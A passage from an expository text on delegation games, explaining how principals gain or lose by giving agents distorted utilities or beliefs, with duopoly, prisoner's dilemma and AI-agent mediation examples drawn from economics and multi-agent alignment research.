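| 3 | 6 | 3 | 18 | 9 |
| 6 | 8 | 2 | 16 | 4 |
| 9 | 10 | 1 | 10 | 1 |

A bonus of 3 is best for the owner. At a bonus of 6, the lower margin offsets the whole gain, and above 6 she would do better with an aligned manager.

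The profits in the table leave out the manager's pay, but that can be small, because one per cent of "profit plus 3 per unit" ranks his choices the same way as the full sum. The owner could also get the same output without the bonus by hiring an optimist who overestimates his margin by 3 and keeps that belief whatever the accounts show.

Real firms may not work this way. Brady (2025), in *Sales or Profits*, objects that economists tend to picture owners giving managers their objectives, when managers actually set a firm's objectives and the board oversees them. Brady considers a target that mixes sales and profit acceptable in theory but difficult in practice.

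The owner of firm 1 would also like to back out once firm 2 has settled on 3 units, because her most profitable output is then 4.5, which would earn her 20.25. If firm 2 suspected that she could quietly tell her manager to produce that much, it would not cut back to 3. So the gain depends on the contract being visible and hard to change. It also depends on the owner of firm 2 not designing a manager of her own.

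### Why a small distortion usually pays

The bonus has two effects on the owner's profit. Her manager no longer chooses the most profitable output given what firm 2 does, which lowers her profit, but firm 2 cuts its own output, which raises it. For a small bonus, the gain is much larger than the loss.

With a bonus of 0.3, firm 1 produces 4.2 and firm 2 produces 3.9. If firm 2 had stayed at 4, firm 1's profit would have fallen from 16 to 15.96, a loss of 0.04. But firm 2 cuts its output by 0.1, which raises firm 1's margin by 0.1 on each of its 4.2 units, a gain of 0.42. If the bonus is a tenth as large, the gain shrinks to about a tenth, but the loss shrinks to a hundredth, or 0.0004. The loss shrinks faster because the aligned manager was already at the top of the profit curve, where it is flat.

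The same argument works for almost any game with smooth payoffs. Let x be the agent's action, y the opponent's, and t the size of the distortion, with t = 0 for an aligned agent. As t changes, the equilibrium actions x(t) and y(t) change too, and the principal's utility changes at the rate

du/dt = (∂u/∂x)·x′(t) + (∂u/∂y)·y′(t).

At t = 0 the agent is choosing x to maximise u, so ∂u/∂x = 0 and the first term disappears. The second term is zero only if the opponent's action doesn't matter to the principal or the distortion doesn't change that action. In the duopoly, each extra unit from firm 2 lowers firm 1's margin by 1 on each of 4 units, so ∂u/∂y = −4. Firm 2 cuts its output by a third of a unit each time the bonus rises by 1. Firm 1's profit therefore initially rises at (−4) × (−1/3) = 4/3 times the rate of the bonus.

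In a decision problem, the second term is zero because there is no opponent whose action could change. Only the small loss from the agent's own action remains, so v = u is best.

### The theorem and its conditions

*What to maximize if you must* (Heifetz, Shannon and Spiegel, 2007) turned this argument into a general theorem. In the paper, a player perceives her payoff as her true payoff plus a distortion. The distortion comes from a family in which a single number sets its degree, and it vanishes when the degree is zero. In one such family, the player adds a multiple of her opponent's payoff to her own, which makes her altruistic if the multiple is positive and spiteful if it is negative.

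By the theorem, for almost every combination of payoffs and families of distortions, if the opponent has no distortion, some nonzero degree of distortion gives the player a higher true payoff in equilibrium than having none. Heifetz and colleagues point out that the perceived payoff could equally be the utility of a delegate. In that case, the theorem implies that in almost every such game a principal can gain by hiring someone whose preferences differ from hers.

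It needs several conditions:

- Each player's actions vary continuously, as prices and quantities do, and payoffs and distortions are smooth functions of them.
- The players reach an equilibrium in which nobody randomises and nobody is at the limit of what he can do.
- That equilibrium has no others immediately around it, so that it is clear where play moves when the distortion changes slightly.
- The opponent knows the distorted utility.

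"Almost every" here means that, in a family of games described by finitely many numbers, the exceptions have a total volume of zero. Heifetz and colleagues also prove a version for all games with sufficiently smooth payoffs, using a substitute for volume that works in infinitely many dimensions. The exceptions include distortions that change nothing, such as adding a fixed sum to the manager's pay, and games in which the players don't affect each other. Games without an equilibrium of the required kind satisfy the theorem automatically, because there is nothing to check.

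The theorem is useful to a principal with a limited choice of agents. If the applicants differ only in how much they care about the size of the firm, she will usually want someone who is not neutral about it. However, the theorem doesn't guarantee that any of them leans in the direction she needs. A slight lean the other way would hurt her, as a little spite does when a little altruism would help.

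It also doesn't guarantee a large gain. Heifetz and colleagues use an example like the duopoly above, except that the products are only partly interchangeable. Each unit a firm produces lowers its rival's margin half as much as it lowers the firm's own. With aligned managers, each firm produces 4.8 and earns 23.04. The best bonus for firm 1, about 0.64, raises its profit to only 23.14. An owner could easily lose more than this 0.10 gain by getting the contract slightly wrong.

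The condition that nobody is at a limit excludes many simple games. In the example from Sourbut and colleagues, an aligned self-driving car gets 3 on a crowded motorway and 2 on an empty beach road. If we add 0.5 to its utility for taking the beach road, it still takes the motorway. When players have only a few actions, small distortions often have no effect, so the analyst has to compare large ones. In the negotiation where both sides move at once, the broker will hold firm against a buyer who also holds firm only if we add more than 1 to his utility for holding firm.

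Heifetz and colleagues were mainly interested in evolution. Armen Alchian and Milton Friedman had argued that competition drives out firms that don't maximise profit. Suppose players with higher true payoffs become more common over time. If the population approached a state where nobody had a distortion, some players with a slight distortion would do better than the rest and multiply, so the population can't settle there. Alchian and Friedman's argument was about competitive markets, so this result doesn't directly refute it. In such a market, a wheat farmer gains almost nothing by distorting her aims, because her output has almost no effect on what other farmers plant.

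### Which way to distort

A spiteful manager, who maximises firm 1's profit minus firm 2's, does as well for the owner as the manager with the bonus. The firms again produce 6 and 3, and firm 1 earns 18. Both managers are aggressive, but this helps the owner only because of how firm 2 responds, so the duopoly doesn't show that the ideal agent is aggressive in general.

Halpern and colleagues give an example of price competition in which the best agent competes less aggressively than his principal would. Two shops stand at opposite ends of a street. Customers live evenly spread along it, and each buys one item from whichever shop is cheaper, including the cost of the trip. Suppose travelling the length of the street costs 16 and the items cost nothing to make. Two aligned managers would each charge 16 and serve half the customers, so each shop would earn 8 per customer on the street.

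One owner now subtracts 12 from her manager's utility for every item he sells. He charges 24, the other shop responds by raising its price to 20, and the first shop keeps three-eighths of the customers. Averaged over all customers on the street, the first shop earns 9 per customer and the other earns 12.5. The penalty therefore increases the owner's profit even though her shop loses customers, and the rival gains even more.

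The second term in the derivative determines the direction of the distortion. In the duopoly, when firm 1 produces more, firm 2 produces less, and that reduction benefits firm 1. On the street, when the first shop raises its price, the second raises its own, and that increase benefits the first shop. Economists call the actions *strategic substitutes* in the first case and *strategic complements* in the second. A principal who didn't know which kind of game her agent would play might choose a distortion that left her worse off.

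### The most that a different utility can achieve

In a game where both sides move at once, no v can give the principal more than she could get by publicly announcing a strategy before the opponent moved. The opponent acts on his own utility, so whatever v is, he plays a best response to the agent's strategy. A principal who could announce that same strategy in advance could bring about the same outcome.

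Economists call this maximum the *Stackelberg payoff*, after Heinrich von Stackelberg, who studied markets in which one firm chooses its output first. In the duopoly, firm 2 responds to an announced q₁ by producing (12 − q₁)/2, so firm 1's profit is q₁(12 − q₁)/2, which reaches its maximum of 18 at q₁ = 6. The bonus of 3 already gives firm 1 a profit of 18, so no other contract could do better. Halpern and colleagues work out the same game on a smaller scale, where the leader produces 0.5 and the follower produces 0.25.

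An agent who doesn't care about anything can also reach this ceiling. If every outcome is the same to him, producing 6 is one of his best responses, and firm 2's best response to 6 is to produce 3. But he would be just as willing to flood the market by producing 12. A manager who is paid only if he produces exactly 6 is safer, and he doesn't need to care about profit either.

The ceiling allows for randomized strategies, which matter for inspections. Suppose a tax office loses 4 if a taxpayer cheats without being audited, 2 if it audits a cheater, 1 if it audits an honest taxpayer, and nothing otherwise. The taxpayer gains 2 by cheating if not audited and loses 8 if audited. The office and the taxpayer choose at the same time.

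An aligned inspector wouldn't audit a taxpayer he knew to be honest, but without audits the taxpayer would cheat, so the taxpayer can't always be honest in equilibrium. Instead, the inspector audits a fifth of the time, the taxpayer cheats a third of the time, and the office loses 1.33 on average. If the office could announce an audit rate just above a fifth, the taxpayer would stop cheating, and the office would lose only about 0.2.

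Now suppose the inspector's v leaves out the cost of an audit, which makes him indifferent about auditing honest taxpayers. He would always audit anyone he thought might be cheating, so in every equilibrium the taxpayer is honest and the inspector audits at least a fifth of the time. The office loses between 0.2 and 1, depending on how often he audits. It always does better than with the aligned inspector, but v alone doesn't determine whether it reaches the ceiling.

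The corresponding upper limit for an agent who moves second is the payoff from announcing a complete plan of responses. In the ultimatum game, announcing "accept" would be worthless, while announcing "accept only 9 or more" would be worth 9.

### When there is nothing to gain

In a *zero-sum game*, where whatever one player wins the other loses, no agent can do better for the principal than an aligned one. Von Neumann proved that such a game with finitely many actions has a *value*, an amount that one player can guarantee herself on average and that the other can stop her from exceeding. An aligned agent gets the principal this value. If she chooses a different utility v for her agent, her opponent can still play the strategy that holds her to the value. He will do something else only if it is at least as good for him, and therefore no better for her.

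A different utility v can easily do worse. Suppose two players each show heads or tails, and the principal wins 1 if they match and loses 1 if they don't. Her aligned agent shows each side half the time and breaks even on average. An agent who loves heads shows it every time, so an opponent who knows this shows tails, and the principal loses 1 every time.

Halpern and colleagues prove a related result, that each player still ends up with the value of the game even if both can choose to treat different payoffs as equal. A commitment that helps one player must hurt the other, who would do better to ignore it. This is why the threats in the earlier examples needed something that both sides could lose, such as the 10 units that disappear when the agent in the ultimatum game rejects an offer.

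The principal also gains nothing if her opponent has a *dominant action*, one that is strictly better for him than any other whatever the agent does. In Sourbut and colleagues' example, the other car always takes the motorway, so a car that prefers the beach road gets 2 instead of 3. Since the opponent never responds to the agent, this is a decision problem again and v = u is best.

That conclusion depends on the order of moves. In the *prisoner's dilemma*, each player can cooperate or defect. In Halpern and colleagues' version, each gets 10 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a player who defects against a cooperator gets 11 and leaves the other with 0. Defecting is dominant when both choose at once. But if the opponent moves first, the principal can use an agent who prefers to copy the opponent's move. The opponent then gets 10 for cooperating and 1 for defecting, so he cooperates.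 The principal gets 10 instead of the 1 she would get with an aligned agent.

### Choosing between equilibria

Hancart (2025), in *The (No) Value of Commitment*, gives a more general condition under which commitment adds nothing. Hancart's principal commits to a set of rules instead of choosing an agent's utility, but the same reasoning applies to announcing a strategy. She can never lose by being able to commit, since she could always commit to what she would have done anyway. And she gains nothing if small changes to her best commitment would still leave the other side willing to respond in a way that gives her the maximum payoff under that commitment. (Hancart also assumes that her payoff and the other side's possible responses are mathematically well behaved.)

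Firm 1's best announcement in the duopoly fails this test, because announcing 6.1 instead of 6 would change firm 2's best response from 3 to 2.95. The broker's best announcement passes, because the buyer would still want to give way if the broker promised to hold firm only 95% of the time.

"Adds nothing" here means that the principal's best outcome was already an equilibrium without commitment. When the broker and buyer move at the same time, the outcome the owner wants is one of several equilibria, and an aligned broker may end up in another. The owner may still want a stubborn broker, because he rules out the equilibria she likes less.

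A *stag hunt* shows that this can benefit everyone. Two hunters each decide whether to go after a stag or a hare. If both hunt the stag, they get 4 each, but a hunter who tries it alone gets 0. A hare is worth 3 whatever the other hunter does. Both hunting the stag is an equilibrium, and so is both hunting hares. An aligned agent will hunt the stag only if he thinks the other hunter is at least 75% likely to join him.

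Suppose the principal gives her agent an extra 4 units of utility for hunting the stag. He now gets at least 4 from the stag and only 3 from a hare, so the stag is his dominant action. The other hunter sees this and joins him, so the principal and the other hunter each get 4. This is the most the game offers, so no v could get the principal more, but this one removes the equilibrium where she gets 3.

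Halpern and colleagues argue that commitment is unnecessary when the players' interests coincide completely, because they can easily coordinate on the best outcome. Interests don't quite coincide in the stag hunt, since a lone stag hunter gets 0 while the other gets 3. Even players with identical payoffs may fail to coordinate if each expects the other to do the wrong thing. Treating different payoffs as equal wouldn't reliably help them, because Halpern and colleagues also prove that every equilibrium of the original game is still an equilibrium afterwards. To rule out the outcome where both hunt hares, the principal needs an agent who would rather hunt a stag alone than bring home a hare, and that agent will come back with nothing if the other hunter goes after hares anyway.

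## What happens when every principal designs its agent?

In the duopoly, a bonus of 3 per unit raised firm 1's profit from 16 to 18 and cut firm 2's from 16 to 9, assuming firm 2's owner did not respond. If she can design her manager's pay too, the owners are in a delegation game, and the best bonus for each depends on what the other offers.

### When both owners reward sales

Fershtman and Judd (1987), in *Equilibrium Incentives in Oligopoly*, worked out what the owners would do. As before, the firms produce q₁ and q₂, and each earns a margin of 12 − q₁ − q₂ on every unit. Let b₁ and b₂ be the bonuses per unit that the owners add to their managers' objectives. The managers see each other's contracts and play best responses, which gives

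q₁ = (12 + 2b₁ − b₂)/3, with a margin of (12 − b₁ − b₂)/3.

Firm 1's profit is the product of the two and is highest when b₁ = 3 − b₂/4. If firm 2 pays no bonus, this gives the earlier bonus of 3. The same formula holds for firm 2's owner with the bonuses swapped, and both formulas hold only when each bonus is 2.4. Each firm then produces 4.8 units instead of 4, the margin falls from 4 to 2.4, and each owner's profit falls from 16 to 11.52.

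Both owners would earn more if both had aligned managers, but neither can bring this about alone. The table gives their profits, with owner 1's first.

| | Owner 2 pays no bonus | Owner 2 pays 2.4 |
|---|---|---|
| **Owner 1 pays no bonus** | 16, 16 | 10.24, 17.92 |
| **Owner 1 pays 2.4** | 17.92, 10.24 | 11.52, 11.52 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. Whatever the other owner does, paying the bonus earns more than not paying it.

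Fershtman and Judd explain the result by noting that each owner acts as a leader towards the other firm's manager. Firm 2's manager, on a bonus of 2.4, produces (14.4 − q₁)/2, and given that response, firm 1's most profitable output is 4.8. Each owner therefore chooses the output a firm would choose if it could move first, but because both do this, total output is higher than either would want.

Customers gain more than the owners lose. If the next buyer would pay 12 − q₁ − q₂ above cost, the customers' surplus rises from 32 to about 46, while the owners' combined profit falls from 32 to about 23.

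An owner with lower costs may even earn more when both owners set bonuses than when both managers are aligned. Suppose firm 2's costs are higher by 3, so its margin is 9 − q₁ − q₂. With aligned managers, the firms produce 5 and 2 units and earn 25 and 4. With the equilibrium bonuses of 3.6 at firm 1 and 0.6 at firm 2, they produce 7.2 and 1.2 units and earn 25.9 and 0.7.

### When rivals match each other's prices

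Now suppose the firms sell similar products and choose prices. Firm 1 sells 12 − 2p₁ + p₂ items, firm 2 sells 12 − 2p₂ + p₁, and the items cost nothing to make. Two aligned managers each charge 4, sell 8 items and earn 32.

As with the two shops on the street, an owner in this market wants a manager who competes less aggressively. When both owners design their managers' utilities, each subtracts 6/11, or about 0.55, for every item her manager sells. Prices rise to 48/11, or about 4.36, and each owner earns about 33.3. They would earn 36 each if they could agree on a price of 6, so the contracts give them about a third of the extra profit they would get from that agreement.

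Sklivas (1987), in *The Strategic Choice of Managerial Incentives*, reached the same two conclusions in the same year. The owners' contracts push the market towards perfect competition when managers choose quantities and towards collusion when managers choose prices.

The outcome again depends on whether the firms' actions are strategic substitutes or strategic complements. If they are substitutes, rivals retreat from aggression, so every owner wants an aggressive manager, and together these managers drive down profits for all the firms. If they are complements, rivals match aggression, so every owner wants a manager who won't start a price war. Fershtman and Judd also describe a mixed case in which firm 1 sets a price and firm 2 sets a quantity. Firm 1's owner then rewards sales to make firm 2's manager cut output, while firm 2's owner may reward restraint to encourage firm 1's manager to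 let prices rise.

### When the distortion shrinks or disappears

A monopolist has no rival to influence, so it wants an aligned manager. With n identical firms that choose quantities, the equilibrium bonus in the example above is 12(n − 1)/(n² + 1). The bonus is 2.4 for two or three firms, 1.07 for ten and 0.12 for a hundred. Fershtman and Judd prove that managers come ever closer to maximising profit as the number of firms grows, so on their account we should expect distorted pay mainly in markets with a few large firms.

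Uncertainty about costs can also reduce the distortion. Fershtman and Judd's owners pay for a weighted mix of profit and sales revenue instead of a bonus per unit. Suppose the price is 16 − q₁ − q₂ and each unit costs 4 to make. In equilibrium, the owners put a weight of 40% on profit and 60% on revenue. A manager paid this way counts only 40% of his costs, so a unit seems to cost him 1.6, which has the same effect as a bonus of 2.4. (If costs are low enough, the weight on profit becomes negative, and the owners penalise profit.)

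If each firm's cost will turn out to be 2 or 6 with equal probability, independently of the other's, the weight on profit rises to 58%. If the two firms' costs always rise and fall together, it is 56%. A manager who ignores a fixed share of his costs is pushed hardest to produce when costs are high, which is when extra output is worth least to the owner. A flat bonus per unit avoids this problem, and its calculated size is 2.4 with or without the uncertainty.

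An owner can also protect her firm by taking away her manager's discretion. If firm 1's manager has orders to produce exactly 4 units, no contract at firm 2 will make him produce less. Firm 2's owner then does best to produce 4 as well, and both firms earn 16. Fershtman and Judd accept that this is also an equilibrium, and that the owners would probably settle on it if the market were perfectly predictable. They defend their own equilibrium by pointing out that owners write contracts before they know the state of the market, and a manager with fixed orders can't adapt to it. But a manager who can adapt to the market can also adapt to the other manager's contract, which gives the other owner a reason to distort that contract.

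### Contracts that support cooperation

Owners can do much better if they aren't limited to paying managers a bonus per unit. *Observable Contracts* (Fershtman, Judd and Kalai, 1991) studies players who act through agents whose contracts everyone knows. It proves that every *Pareto-optimal* outcome of the original game can become the only subgame-perfect equilibrium of the delegation game. An outcome is Pareto optimal if no other outcome is better for one player without being worse for another. Game theorists call results like this, which show that a very wide range of outcomes is possible, *folk theorems*.

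A prisoner's dilemma shows the basic idea, though not the full theorem. Two players get 3 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. Aligned agents both defect, so each principal gets 1.

Suppose each principal changes one number in her agent's utility, so that he values exploiting a cooperator at 3 instead of 5. An agent who is sure that the other will cooperate is now indifferent between cooperating and defecting, so mutual cooperation is an equilibrium. If there is any chance that the other will defect, he strictly prefers to defect, which protects his principal. A rival whose agent defects even 1% of the time will face defection and get at most 1, so she can't improve on the 3 she gets from cooperation.

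The arrangement works only if the agents cooperate when they are indifferent, and the slightest doubt makes them defect. Mutual defection also remains an equilibrium, whereas under Fershtman and colleagues' theorem the desired outcome is the only equilibrium.

Lowering the value of exploitation to 2 makes the agent strictly prefer to cooperate with a cooperator, but it also makes him exploitable. He will cooperate whenever he thinks the other is more than 50% likely to do so, so a rival principal could field an agent that defects almost half the time and get nearly 4.

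She can do this through her agent's utility alone. Suppose her agent values exploiting the other at 1, being exploited at 9, and the other two outcomes at 0. In the only equilibrium, he cooperates half the time and the other agent cooperates 90% of the time, so she averages 3.65 and the other principal averages 1.65. The other principal could respond by making her own agent hate being exploited. If he values it at −98, he cooperates only when he is at least 99% sure that the other agent will cooperate, but a rival could still get about 3.02. He remains exploitable to some degree as long as he values exploiting the other agent at less than 3, and if he values it at more than 3, he defects.

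The duopoly allows the same kind of design. Suppose each manager wants profit up to 18 and is indifferent to any more. If both produce 3 units, the margin is 6 and both reach 18, so neither has a reason to change. Firm 2's owner can't gain by hiring a manager who chooses a different quantity. If firm 1's manager can still make 18, at most 18 is left for firm 2, because the firms' combined profit can't exceed 36. If firm 1's manager can't make 18, he maximises profit, and firm 2 earns at most 18, the profit of a firm that announces its output first.

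So the owners can earn 18 each in a market where sales bonuses left them with 11.52. But this design has the same weakness as the one in the prisoner's dilemma. When one firm produces 3 units, the other's manager is indifferent between all outputs from 3 to 6, and each firm producing 4 units is still an equilibrium.

These managers treat different payoffs as equal, so they have the coarse preferences that Halpern and colleagues study. Halpern and colleagues prove that two players with such preferences can sustain any Pareto-optimal outcome that gives each at least her Stackelberg payoff, which is 18 in the duopoly. They also find that, in a broad class of games, when both players depart from a best response in this way, each gives the other a higher payoff than a best response would. For example, a manager content with 18 produces 3 when the rival produces 3, although 4.5 would earn the firm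 more. Under the equilibrium bonus, each manager instead produces 4.8, which is more than the profit-maximizing response of 3.6. Whether delegation makes the firms compete harder or cooperate therefore depends on the contracts the owners can write as well as on the market.

### Agents that read each other's code

If the agents are programs, the principals can get cooperation without relying on indifference. In 2004, Moshe Tennenholtz proposed *program equilibrium*, in which each principal submits a program that can read the other's source code before it acts. One such program cooperates if the other program's text is identical to its own, and defects otherwise. If both principals submit this program, each gets 3. If one principal submits anything else, the other's program defects and she gets at most 1, so she strictly prefers not to deviate.

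The rule is brittle, because an extra blank line in one program is enough to make both defect. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Commitment ability in multipolar AI scenarios* also points out that this work assumes source code is transparent, and finds that assumption a poor fit for AI whose progress comes mostly from reinforcement learning. Someone who reads the code of a trained network learns little about how it will behave.

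A player can also make a commitment depend on another player's commitment without using source code, much as a shop does when it promises to match any competitor's price. *A Commitment Folk Theorem* (Kalai, Kalai and colleagues, 2010) proves that in a two-person game such conditional commitments can support every feasible pair of payoffs that gives each player at least what she could guarantee herself alone. *Commitment games with conditional information revelation* gives examples in which players with private information reach an efficient outcome only if they can also make what they reveal conditional.

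A wide range of equilibria includes bad ones. In the prisoner's dilemma, each player can guarantee herself a payoff of 1, so conditional commitments can support 3 for each. They can also support a plan in which both cooperate half the time and player 1 defects while player 2 cooperates the other half, which gives them 4 and 1.5. Player 2 would accept this if she believed the alternative was mutual defection. The principals still have to settle which equilibrium to play, and their interests in that choice conflict.

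### Choosing what an agent believes

A principal can also influence other players by choosing an agent with mistaken beliefs. In *Biased-Belief Equilibrium*, Heller and Winter (2020) give each player a rule that maps the opponent's actual strategy to the player's belief about it. Each then plays a best response to that belief. In equilibrium, neither player could get a higher true payoff with a different rule. Heller and Winter mainly interpret these rules as the product of social learning, but they also interpret them as rules that principals choose for their agents.

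In the duopoly, a manager who underestimates his rival's output by 2.4 units behaves exactly like one with a bonus of 2.4. If both owners hire such managers, each firm produces 4.8 while its manager expects the other to produce 2.4. In the market where firms set prices, the equivalent manager overestimates his rival's price by 12/11, so he expects about 5.45 when the price is about 4.36.

In both markets, the manager thinks his rival is kinder than the rival really is. Heller and Winter call this wishful thinking and show that it occurs whenever both players' actions are strategic substitutes or both are strategic complements. It has opposite effects in the two markets, because a manager who expects his rival to hold back output produces more, while one who expects his rival to charge a high price raises his own.

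In mixed games, where one player retreats from aggression and the other matches it, equilibrium beliefs are too pessimistic instead. Suppose firm 1's manager matches kindness and firm 2's manager takes advantage of it. Firm 1's owner wants her manager to be less kind, because firm 2's manager would then become kinder. Her manager will be less kind if he expects little kindness from his rival. Firm 2's owner wants her manager to be kinder, so that firm 1's manager will match him. Firm 2's manager takes advantage of kindness when he expects it, so he will be kinder if he too expects little.

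Beliefs are a weaker tool than utilities in the prisoner's dilemma. An agent who does best by defecting whatever the other player does will defect whatever he believes, so biasing his beliefs doesn't help. More generally, Heller and Winter show that biased beliefs add no new outcomes if at least one player has a dominant action. In many other games, the choice of beliefs leads to its own folk theorem unless further conditions are met. For example, an agent must think an action more likely when it really becomes more likely, and the opponent must not react to changes in the agent's beliefs that the opponent can't notice.

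A biased manager also has to stay biased. Heller and Winter suggest that people preserve useful biases by reading one-sided news, following an ideology or having a trusting character.

### Why aligned agents can still fail their principals

Principals can gain individually but lose collectively by distorting their agents' preferences, but they can also all do badly when their agents are perfectly aligned. In a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 101, 100, 1 and 0, two perfectly aligned agents defect and get 1 for each principal, when cooperation would have given each 100. Sourbut and colleagues prove that the loss in such games can be arbitrarily close to the full difference between the best and worst conceivable results, even when perfectly aligned agents make no mistakes.

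Agents that nearly agree with each other can still do badly. Conitzer's two agents each want high quality but get a small bonus for choosing the lower quality of the two. If we make the steps between quality levels a hundred times finer and the bonuses a hundred times smaller, the agents' interests become almost identical. They still undercut each other all the way down to 0, because an agent that cuts quality by one step gains slightly more from the bonus than it loses from the lower quality. Sourbut and colleagues prove that, even in games with a single equilibrium, the loss can approach its maximum as the agents' preferences get ever closer to each other.

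They therefore measure three things in addition to each agent's alignment with its principal:

- *Individual capability* is how close an agent comes to a best response, on a scale where its worst available response scores 0 and its best scores 1.
- *Collective alignment* is how close the agents' preferences are to those of an imaginary agent that wants the highest total for the group.
- *Collective capability* is how far the agents get from the worst equilibrium towards the best average they could achieve, with an adjustment for their individual mistakes.

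If the two self-driving cars share their passengers' preferences, both take the motorway and get 3 each, when they could average 4 by taking turns to use it alone. Both are playing best responses, so their individual capability is 1, but their collective capability is 0. Taking turns would raise their collective capability to 1. Each passenger would ideally have the motorway to herself, which is worth 6. The gap between 4 and 6 comes from a conflict of interest, which cooperation cannot remove.

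Sourbut and colleagues' main theorem puts an upper limit on how far the principals' average utility falls short of the best they could achieve. When each agent's utility has the same scale relative to its principal's, the limit is the sum of three terms. One grows with the misalignment between agents and principals, another is what the agents could lose through individual mistakes, and the last is

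(1 − collective capability) × (best average − worst equilibrium average).

For the aligned cars, the first two terms are 0 and the last is (1 − 0) × (4 − 3) = 1, which equals the passengers' loss.

The condition about scale matters when a group of agents maximises its total utility. An agent that acts on 100u + 50 is aligned, but it counts for a hundred times as much in that total as one that acts on u. Suppose two agents can give their principals either 10 and 0 or 6 and 6. If the first agent's utility is 100 times its principal's and the second's equals its principal's, the agents' total is 1,000 for the first option and 606 for the second, so they choose the first. The principals' total is then 10 instead of 12. Perfect alignment and perfect cooperation alone guarantee only that no principal could do better without another doing worse.

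Sourbut and colleagues tested their measures on randomly generated games. They varied one measure at a time while holding the others at 0.9, with 25 games at each step and about ten possible outcomes per game. The principals' average utility rose with every measure and depended more on alignment than on capability. They attribute this to how easy it is to coordinate in small games. The pattern held in games with up to 1,000 outcomes, though the theoretical limits became looser. Games with random payoffs lack the structure of a market or a negotiation, so the relative importance of the measures could be quite different in those settings.

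In a second experiment, they tried to estimate the measures from samples of play and payoffs in 100 random games. Alignment was much easier to estimate than capability. To judge how capable an agent is, an observer has to know what it could have achieved, and an agent that always plays the same way never reveals this. The observer also needs to see agents act both alone and together, since skill at one doesn't imply skill at the other.

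### Handing the game to an intermediary

Players may also delegate to the same agent, such as a platform that sets prices for many sellers. This agent can coordinate the players' actions, which benefits them but can harm their customers. In *Delegation in Strategic Environments and Equilibrium Uniqueness*, Sandomirskiy and Wincelberg (2026) ask when a regulator can rule out such coordination without knowing anything about the agent's aims.

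The answer depends on what the intermediary can do to a player who opts out. A weak intermediary can't react, so the other players still do what it had planned for them. A strong intermediary can direct all the others to hurt her. In the prisoner's dilemma, a weak intermediary can achieve only mutual defection, because anyone it tells to cooperate would do better by opting out and defecting. A strong one can achieve mutual cooperation, because if a player opts out, the other will defect and she will get 1 instead of 3.

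Sandomirskiy and Wincelberg characterise the games in which even a strong intermediary can't change the outcome. In these games, up to positive affine transformations of the players' utilities, one combination of actions gives a higher total payoff than any other, and each player can guarantee herself her payoff from it by playing her part. The table gives an invented example.

| | Player 2 chooses A | Player 2 chooses B |
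|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 chooses A** | 1, 1 | 1.2, 0.5 |
| **Player 1 chooses B** | 0.5, 1.2 | 1.5, 0.3 |

Each player gets at least 1 by choosing A. Every outcome except (A, A) has a total payoff below 2, so any plan that sometimes leads to another outcome gives at least one player less than 1 on average, and she will opt out. A isn't a dominant action, since player 1 would rather choose B if player 2 did. A regulator who wants to prevent collusion therefore doesn't have to make competing the best choice in every situation. Sandomirskiy and Wincelberg argue that the fines or payments needed to create a game like this are often far smaller than those needed to make competing dominant.

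Weak intermediaries are also powerless in broad classes of two-player contests, in which players spend effort to win a prize. Sandomirskiy and Wincelberg show that if such a contest has an equilibrium in which neither player randomises and each would strictly lose by changing her action, a weak intermediary can't get the players to save effort and share the prize.

### Mediating the choice of agents

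A third party can also step in earlier, while principals are still choosing their agents. Madmon and Tennenholtz argue for this in the case of AI agents in *Agentic AI Design Should be Mediated to Promote Social Welfare*. They treat the choice of an agent as a game of its own, in which each principal picks a model, a prompt and a set of tools, and her payoff also depends on what the others pick. The agents needn't have utility functions, because the game specifies each principal's payoff for every combination of agents.

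In one example, two players choose software to negotiate a contract. Each can use a good but costly model or a cheap one, and player 2 can add a tool that looks up market prices. Better models create more value to share, while the tool shifts bargaining power to player 2. In the only equilibrium, both use cheap models, player 2 uses the tool, and each gets a payoff of 3.90. Two good models without the tool would give players 1 and 2 payoffs of 3.91 and 4.23, but each player could then gain by changing its own choice.

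If the platform bans the tool, the players still choose cheap models, but the total rises from 7.80 to 8.47. Player 1 now gets 4.62 and player 2 gets 3.85, slightly less than before. The ban therefore helps the pair at player 2's expense, and she would vote against it unless player 1 compensated her. (Finding changes that leave no principal worse off is a separate problem.)

A mediator may be able to help without restricting anyone or spending anything. Suppose two parties must choose between a free-form and a structured format for their agents' messages. The first party gets 5 and the second gets 3 if both choose free-form, the first gets 3 and the second gets 5 if both choose structured, and each gets −2 if the formats differ. The mediator promises a bonus worth 8 to any party who chooses free-form when the other doesn't. Free-form is now the best choice for each party whatever the other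 does, so both choose it and the mediator never pays. The promise only works if the parties believe the mediator could pay.

Madmon and Tennenholtz also built a game from data on language models that bargain with each other. Alice and Bob each choose one of 13 models, and their payoffs are the models' average results over many bargaining situations. In the only equilibrium, Alice uses Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Bob uses Claude 3.7 Sonnet, for a total payoff of about 0.073. If a platform allowed only Google's Gemini models, excluding one outdated version, the total would rise by about 11%. If it instead recommended a pair of models and gave vouchers to those who followed the recommendation, the total would rise by about 30%, and the vouchers would cost about 10% of the original total.

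These models are now several generations old. The gains were calculated from a payoff table, and nobody has observed real users responding to such a scheme. The restriction to Gemini models also has to exclude the outdated version. Otherwise, the game gains another equilibrium in which both players use that version and do worse than without a mediator. A platform would need accurate estimates of all the payoffs to know which models to remove, and would have to update those estimates whenever a new model came out.

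Madmon and Tennenholtz consider the objection that markets may correct themselves and that a clumsy mediator could stifle innovation. They reply that researchers should work out when mediation is needed, and they don't claim that it always is. They also acknowledge that mediation can harm people outside the game, and suggest including those people in the model as players. In the duopoly, these would be the customers. A mediator who persuaded both owners to drop their sales bonuses would raise the owners' combined profit by about 9 and cost the customers about 14.

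## What if the other players cannot see the agent's utility, or it can be changed?

So far, every gain from a distorted v has depended on the other players knowing about it and on the principal leaving it in place. Real contracts are mostly private, and the parties can usually agree to change them. Either fact can eliminate the principal's advantage, but not in every game.

### Hidden contracts when both sides move at once

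In the duopoly, firm 1's owner gained from a bonus of 3 per unit only because firm 2 saw the contract and cut its output. If firm 2 expects the bonus but can't see the contract, the owner can't affect firm 2's output by changing the contract. She is back in a decision problem, so she would secretly drop the bonus. Firm 2 can work this out, so it won't expect the bonus. The original outcome, where each firm produces 4 units and earns 16, is the only one in which firm 2 guesses the contract correctly and the owner has no reason to change it.

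The argument works for any game in which both sides move at once. If the opponent can't see v, his strategy can't depend on it, so the principal wants an agent who plays a best response according to the principal's own utility. In equilibrium the opponent guesses the agent's strategy correctly and plays a best response to it. The two strategies therefore form a Nash equilibrium of the game without agents.

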